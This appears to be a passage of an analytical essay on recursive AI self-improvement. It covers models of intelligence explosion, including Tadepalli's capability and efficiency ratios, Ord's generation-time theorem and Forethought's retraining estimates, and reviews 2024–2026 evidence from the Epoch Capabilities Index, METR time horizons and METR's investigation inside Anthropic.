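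where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. Suppose both stand at 100, so that ability is 10,000. AI researchers might then make the algorithms a hundred times better, and on the same hardware ability wouldn't change at all. If the laboratory later opened a data centre ten times as large, ability would rise a hundredfold, ten times as much as it would have with the old algorithms. People who watched only the ability of released models would get little warning of this jump, but those who watched the building site would have months or years.

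## Whether research ability rises smoothly, and how long each round takes

The product *S* × *H* and the equation built on it depend on two assumptions that are separate from the exponents. First, the product treats AI workforces with the same total output as equally good at research, whether they consist of many weak systems or a few strong ones. If that is wrong, research could speed up abruptly even though software and hardware improve smoothly. Second, the equation has every improvement taking effect as soon as it is found, so if there are delays, it exaggerates how explosive the feedback can be.

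### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The first assumption treats research effort as a simple sum. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Hiring more students doesn't help much if none of them can think of an experiment worth running.

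Adding up individual abilities can also undervalue a workforce. In an afterthought to his 1985 model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff preferred two experts in the same head to two in the same room. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, whereas every part of a large machine can access the knowledge in the other parts. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do much more than *n* times the research. He had assumed that matching the world's computer scientists would take 10,000 machines of human ability, but now thought this number at least three to ten times too high.

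Either way, a change in what AI can do may matter more than an equal change in the amount of AI. When a laboratory's AI gains an ability that research needs, every copy gains it at once.

### Work that only people can do

Thorstad's point that one slow step can hold up a whole process also applies to steps that only people can do. If people must do a share *q* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/*q* (Amdahl's law). Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises this limit from 10 times to 100 times, and cutting it to zero removes the limit.

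Whether research speeds up smoothly therefore depends on how *q* falls. If *q* halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year. If *q* falls by ten percentage points a year, the ceiling is only 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and it disappears in the tenth year. If AI works a thousand times as fast as people by then, research goes from about ten times its original pace to a thousand times within that last year. So a steady decline in human work can produce a sudden takeoff. People could see it coming by tracking the human share, but would get little warning from the pace of research. The halving pattern is more likely if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

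Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company's staff are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and recognising dead ends. It supposes that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Automating the rest could then speed up research by a factor of at most 11 if that share is 9%, or 100 if it is 1%. Anthropic answers the objection that this remaining work matters most by arguing that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. It says that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which AI already does well.

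Automation can also create new human work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes it instantly and a person checks it, the team gets through eleven times as many changes, but having AI write more changes would only lengthen the review queue. Anthropic also has AI do some of the checking, but it found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

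Better data on *q* would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time. These records can mislead, because researchers whose AI does 90% of their old work will spend all their time on the other 10%. Estimating *q* therefore requires estimating how long the automated tasks would have taken without AI.

### Abler AI and cheaper AI

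In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in two ways. *Capability*, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so the human-only share *q* is 1 − α. *Efficiency*, written ν, is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI are fixed. Efficiency times computing power gives the amount of AI labour, which corresponds to *S* × *H*.

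The model also has a sigma, which here measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. At a sigma of zero, the ceiling on research effort is 1/*q*, as in Amdahl's law. At higher values it is

$$q^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table shows research effort at a sigma of 0.5, as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Work only people can do | AI labour equals human labour | 10 times as much | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
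|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

Cheaper AI moves a laboratory along a row of the table, and more capable AI moves it down a column. When AI labour only equals human labour, research effort is twice the human level in every row, as in the parity argument. More capable AI adds nothing in that case, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. With 100 times as much AI labour, cutting the human share of tasks from 10% to 1% almost doubles research effort. With 10,000 times as much, the same cut raises effort about fiftyfold. A laboratory could therefore build up a large surplus of cheap AI labour that does little good until AI learns the last few tasks, much like a hardware overhang.

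To find out when growth explodes, Tadepalli ties both kinds of progress to a general level of technology *A*, which follows the equation with lambda and beta. Efficiency rises as $A^{\eta}$, and the human-only share falls as $A^{-\mu}$. The exponents eta (η) and mu (μ) set how much each benefits from better technology. On fixed hardware and with a fixed number of people, an explosion requires both

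$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

The first ratio is *r*, with software quality measured as efficiency. The second is how many times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the smaller ratio determines growth. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that still need humans hold research back. Without efficiency gains, a workforce of constant size faces ever harder problems, even if AI becomes more capable.

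Tadepalli estimates both ratios from growth rates. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives an $r_E$ of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The estimate measures capability using the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. With a sigma of 0.61, this gives an $r_C$ of 3.45.

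When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, so on these figures making AI cheaper to run is more likely to be the bottleneck than making it more capable.

The evidence on capability is thin, however. The 60% comes from fifteen tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour lowers the figure to 30% and $r_C$ to about 1.4. If sigma is also zero, $r_C$ falls to 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which choosing a research direction lacks. If AI can't learn to choose directions well, longer horizons won't reduce the human share as the formula predicts.

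The efficiency figure combines four estimates, three of which range from 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth is about 9% a year because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Without it, $r_E$ would be about 1.26. Efficiency growth matters more than any other input. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases where efficiency grew fastest and in none of the fifth where it grew slowest.

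The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and its human-only share never reaches zero, so it can't represent the steady fall to zero that makes takeoff most abrupt. It also treats AI that is better than the best people at a task as only more efficient. Ten mediocre research plans can then equal one excellent plan, so the problem with the first-year students recurs within each task. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

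### How abruptly self-improvement begins

A simpler model treats abruptness as an adjustable setting. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a LessWrong post, starts from Bostrom's equation and adds a function *f* for the fraction of an AI's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\bigl(c+s\,f(I)\,I\bigr)\,I$$

Here *c* is the constant effort of people, and *s* is the strength of self-improvement. As the AI approaches human level, *f* rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve whose steepness depends on a parameter *d*. Self-improvement switches on all at once if *d* is infinite, but begins earlier and builds up gradually if *d* is lower. The post treats a *d* of zero as no self-improvement, which leaves ordinary exponential growth.

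In one comparison, the post scales time so that growth without self-improvement doubles about every 23 years, the doubling time it gives for the world economy. The first three doublings then take about 9, 4 and 1 years with a gradual start, and 23, 23 and about 1 with an abrupt start. The gradual version meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, yet it completes its third doubling after about 14 years, compared with 47 for the abrupt one. The author calls the scaling to the economy "irresponsible" and says these were the second settings tried, so the timings are only illustrations.

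Abruptness is separate from speed in this model. Lowering *s* to 0.1 makes takeoff much slower even if self-improvement starts suddenly. Conversely, the author told a commenter that if growth is smooth but steep enough, a project a few months ahead could leave everyone else behind, which outsiders would see as a jump.

The model can't show whether an explosion will happen, because it assumes Bostrom's falling recalcitrance. It sets lambda to 1 and beta to 0 in the general equation, so any lasting self-improvement eventually sends the curve to infinity. The value of *d* changes how much warning people get. Nobody has measured *d*, but if the human share of the work fell steadily to zero, the effect would be like that of a high *d*.

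### When improvements arrive in rounds

In all these equations, AI can use an improvement immediately. In reality, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines how explosive the feedback can be.

In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, each round doubles computing speed and takes half as long as the one before. The rounds of 2, 1, ½ years and so on add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If a factory always needs at least three months to produce a new generation of chips, speed stays finite. The first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, which makes computers 16 times as fast after 45 months. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years and 512 times as fast after five.

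In Solomonoff's original, growth is continuous rather than divided into rounds. With only human researchers, the cost of computing halves every four years. A fixed yearly budget buys AI researchers, who speed up the halving. By the time they equal the world's computer scientists in number, the cost is halving every two years. If the budget would at first buy a tenth of that number each year, the research community becomes infinite after about 11 years. A budget ten times as large shortens this to less than five years, and one a tenth as large lengthens it to more than 21. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

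### Ord's theorem

Ord shows that if rounds always take the same time, ability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a round takes a year and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years, which is much faster than exponential growth. The continuous equation with the same rule, $dA/dt=A^2$, also starting from 1, reaches infinity after one year.

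Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Let $T_n$ be the length of the *n*th round and $\Delta A_n$ the ability it adds. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

For ability to become infinite in a limited time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, and their total gain must not level off. Solomonoff's rounds of 2, 1 and ½ years shrink fast enough to fit, but Moravec's rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ don't. Rounds with a minimum length can't fit either. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, ability becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

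Ord illustrates how sharp the conditions are with two extreme cases. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level, but ability never becomes infinite. In the other, rounds shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and ability becomes infinite even though the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

The same cases show that whether ability ever becomes infinite is a poor guide to the speed of takeoff. If ability starts at 1, in the first case it reaches a 620-digit number after 25 months, though it never becomes infinite. In the second it does become infinite, but that takes a century, and after ten years it is only about 11. A proof that ability can't become infinite is therefore no evidence that takeoff will be slow.

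Applying fixed rounds to the general equation gives a less extreme comparison. In the earlier example, lambda is 0.6, beta is 0.3, and software improves at 20% a year when AI takes over. Suppose the laboratory updates its AI researchers only once a year, so they work at a constant rate between updates.

| | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 17 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers updated continuously | 21 | about 2,150 | infinite (at 16.7 years) | |
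| AI researchers updated once a year | 15 | about 240 | about 1,900 | about 2 million |

Yearly rounds delay a thousandfold improvement by just under two years, but they don't change the threshold at *r* = 1. During each round, $S^{\beta}$ rises by an amount proportional to $S_n^{\lambda}$, where $S_n$ is the quality of the AI researchers' software at the start of the round. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, so that *r* is above 1, this gain eventually becomes much larger than the starting level. Each round then raises software quality to roughly the power *r*, apart from a constant factor, which makes growth double exponential. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, it is slower. Fixed rounds prevent software quality from becoming infinite in finite time, but a gradual takeoff still requires low returns or some other constraint.

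### How short a round can become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He expects some feedback loops, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to take decades. Designing a better way to train models takes months. AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains from that loop to run out quickly.

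He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over, rounds would shorten and growth would accelerate. Once rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each round still improved ability by the same percentage. Finally, it would level off as the possible improvements ran out.

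Training is the most obvious source of delay in software research. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model took about three months, while major new models came out one to two years apart. A laboratory can use some of its software gains to shorten training, as in Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining. If the pace of software research would otherwise double after every five doublings of software quality, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time as well. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

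The delay is greater if AI takes over research suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. Forethought also simulated this case, with software quality initially doubling about every month. The laboratory splits its computing power equally between finding better algorithms and training its AI further. The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
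|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long, and Forethought thinks the explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months. That counts against a takeoff within days or weeks, but not against one within a year or two. Forethought describes the note as rough, and it leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running the same model. If those gains are large, takeoff could be much faster.

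Forethought's curves still reach infinity because the simulation sets no limit on how fast training can become. Forethought warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if a laboratory can't split training across enough chips to shorten it. Ord's minimum generation time would also lengthen the delay near the end of the curve. But even if rounds can't get shorter than a month, an AI that doubles its software quality in each monthly round would improve it about 4,000-fold in a year.

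Human review may set the minimum length of a round. If staff need ten days to test and approve each new model, there can be at most 36 rounds a year, however fast the AI does everything else. A laboratory could remove this limit by letting AI approve its own successors, so the length of a round depends partly on how much human oversight the laboratory chooses to keep.

In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't conclude that the process is safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

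## Whether AI help has already changed the rate of progress

In 2023 AI did almost none of the work of AI research, but by 2026 it wrote most of the code at some leading laboratories. Progress over those years is therefore a first test of the three positions. On the gradual view, the growth rate should have stayed nearly constant, and on the accelerating view it should have risen steadily. People who expect a hard takeoff predict that the rate will stay flat and then jump, because they think the decisive change comes only when AI can do the hardest parts of research.

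These predictions differ little early on. When AI supplies a quarter of the research effort, total effort is a third larger than human effort alone. With a lambda of 0.6, software then improves about 19% faster, before harder problems offset part of the gain. An observer has to detect a change of that size on scales that nobody designed to measure *S* × *H*.

### What a straight line means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index has no natural unit, and *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on such a scale means little until someone relates the points to something outside the index.

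Cunningham and colleagues tie the index to computing power. In Epoch AI's data, it rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise it by the same amount. Under that assumption, the index tracks algorithmic efficiency times training computing power, which is the closest measure of *S* × *H* available to outsiders. If the index rises in a straight line over time, this product is growing exponentially, and if the line bends upward, the product's growth rate is increasing.

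The table applies this conversion to the slopes Epoch AI reports. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Models | ECI points a year | Implied growth in *S* × *H* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models before April 2024 | 8 | 3.4-fold a year | 6.8 months |
| Best models after April 2024 | 15 | 10-fold a year | 3.6 months |
| Best models since the first reasoning models (September 2024) | 14 | 8.6-fold a year | 3.9 months |
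| Models without reasoning | 6 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |

The conversion is rough. In the first row, it gives less growth than the computing used for training alone, which rose four- to fivefold a year. It shows more reliably whether growth was steady than how fast it was. Since *S* × *H* grows at the rate *g* + *h*, the total could also grow steadily while software progress sped up and hardware progress slowed down.

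METR measures time horizons in a natural unit, the hours a skilled person needs for a task. It plots them on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. A straight line also means that *S* × *H* is growing exponentially, if each doubling of *S* × *H* lengthens the horizon by the same factor. That can't hold indefinitely, because an AI that never made mistakes would have an infinite horizon with a finite *S* × *H*. The plotted line could therefore curve upwards even if *S* × *H* kept growing at the same exponential rate.

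METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for its January 2026 update. Chan and colleagues estimate from the new figures that the doubling time since 2024 has been about three months.

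The latest time horizons are hard to use. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark gives horizons of about 6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. By April 2026 the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, but Globaia notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so a model that completes nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought 100 hours was a reasonable guess for the end of 2026. That is about three doublings from Opus 4.6, which would happen if the trend since 2024 continued, but METR couldn't confirm it with its current tasks.

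### A change of slope before AI could help

Epoch AI finds that progress on both measures sped up in 2024, by 90% on its own index in April and by 40% on METR's horizons in October. AI help is a poor explanation for either acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much use to researchers. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

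In the general equation, a discovery like this can raise the growth rate without any feedback from AI. The faster growth may also be temporary. Popst suspects that laboratories were scaling up methods that need a lot of computing power from a very low starting point. A laboratory that starts by giving a method 1% of its computing power can scale it up a hundredfold on existing hardware, but after that only as fast as the hardware grows.

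Epoch AI later fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines described those three best. So the public record up to early 2026 looks more like one change of slope than a continuous acceleration. But Epoch AI had warned in its paper introducing the index that looking for a single breakpoint is a simplification, since real accelerations might be more continuous.

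A slow acceleration would be very hard to see in this record. If the index was rising by 14 points a year in September 2024, and that rate then grew by 20% a year, progress would be 44% faster after two years. Yet the index would never be more than about 1.5 points from a straight line drawn between the start and end of that period. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o3, is 3.2 points wide. The straight line Epoch AI finds after September 2024 is therefore compatible with both constant growth and the modest speed-up that AI help should bring at first.

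### How much of the research AI does

The labs' own figures for how much of the work AI does have changed far more than the capability index. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

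That share reaches 90% late in 2027 if it follows a straight line through the two figures, or early that year if it follows an S-curve, as AI's share of research effort does in the model. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude plausibly does nearly all of the research by the end of 2027.

Neither figure measures AI's share of research effort. Code that takes almost no effort to write may be worth less than the code people used to write, and AI may also help a great deal with research that people still lead. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tries to estimate research productivity from code output. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher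 gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

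METR treats those polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording. Another reason for doubt is that an influential 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

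By contrast, Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. If the hardest tasks limit the rate of progress, flat results on those tasks matter more than a steep rise in AI-written code. But they don't favour the gradual view over a hard takeoff, because both predict flat results until AI masters those tasks.

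### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR was then partway through an eleven-week investigation inside the company, with access to staff, computing data and unreleased models' scores, and it published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

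The comparison period starts in March 2024, so most of it already includes the faster progress that came with reasoning models. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the new acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Since 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On these central estimates, Anthropic's statement in September and METR's in November don't contradict each other.

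If hardware contributes no more than before, software progress must have sped up by more than the index. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and hardware each supplied half of the earlier progress. On that assumption, if total progress is 1.9 times as fast, software is improving 2.8 times as fast. With a lambda of 0.6, AI would have to supply about three-quarters of all research effort to cause even 80% of that increase.

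Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research in August, so one of these figures must be a poor guide to the other. AI assistance may help research much more than the share of work that AI leads would suggest. Staff interviewed by METR supported this, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The index may also overstate the speedup. METR warns that it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

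The best public models haven't shown a doubling in the pace of progress. If every laboratory had doubled its pace in October 2025 and released its models immediately, the best public models would have been about 14 points above the old trend a year later. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models can see one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's higher estimate depends on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest of these unreleased models, gave a speed-up of 1.7.

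Outsiders can't check the inside view. METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

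METR's result is still more than many informed people expected. Its own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert had expected even less. His Interconnects article *State of play of AI progress* was a reply to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI research becomes twice and eventually a hundred times as fast. The article called this very unlikely and predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration.

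Lambert reasoned that research depends on messy judgements about data, while AI is best at improving a score that a computer can check. He adds in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and computing power a laboratory uses on a problem, the more of the work is repetition, which amounts to a low lambda. The public index still fits his forecast, but progress inside Anthropic doesn't if METR is right.

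### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Research can become twice as fast without causing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback would keep accelerating progress if human staff and computing power stopped growing. They take *r*, the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research inputs, to be 1, because each has roughly tripled every year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points make research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point.

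Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point over the 16 points, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

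This result could easily change. With an *r* of 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 9%. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Anthropic's staff became twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, as their polls suggest, the feedback passed the threshold unless the two models are more than 4.5 points apart. But METR gives those polls almost no weight. Two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

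Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, the multiplication factor is 0.6, so each software gain eventually grows to 2.5 times its original size. In the long run, progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it doesn't keep accelerating. METR's doubling would fit this case. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

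Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI improves only some parts of its own development and the other parts soon hold progress back, as in Amdahl's law. They think acceleration will most likely come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. METR measured its doubling on these same tasks, so a spurt could look like the start of a larger acceleration.

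More data from the laboratories would help to tell these cases apart. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much any company spends on running AI for its own research. The next year of progress will also help. If the feedback is below the threshold, Anthropic's pace should level off once AI stops taking over new kinds of work. If it is above, each gain of a few points on the index should take less time than the one before. METR found no sign that a major bottleneck would appear in the twelve months after its report, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.
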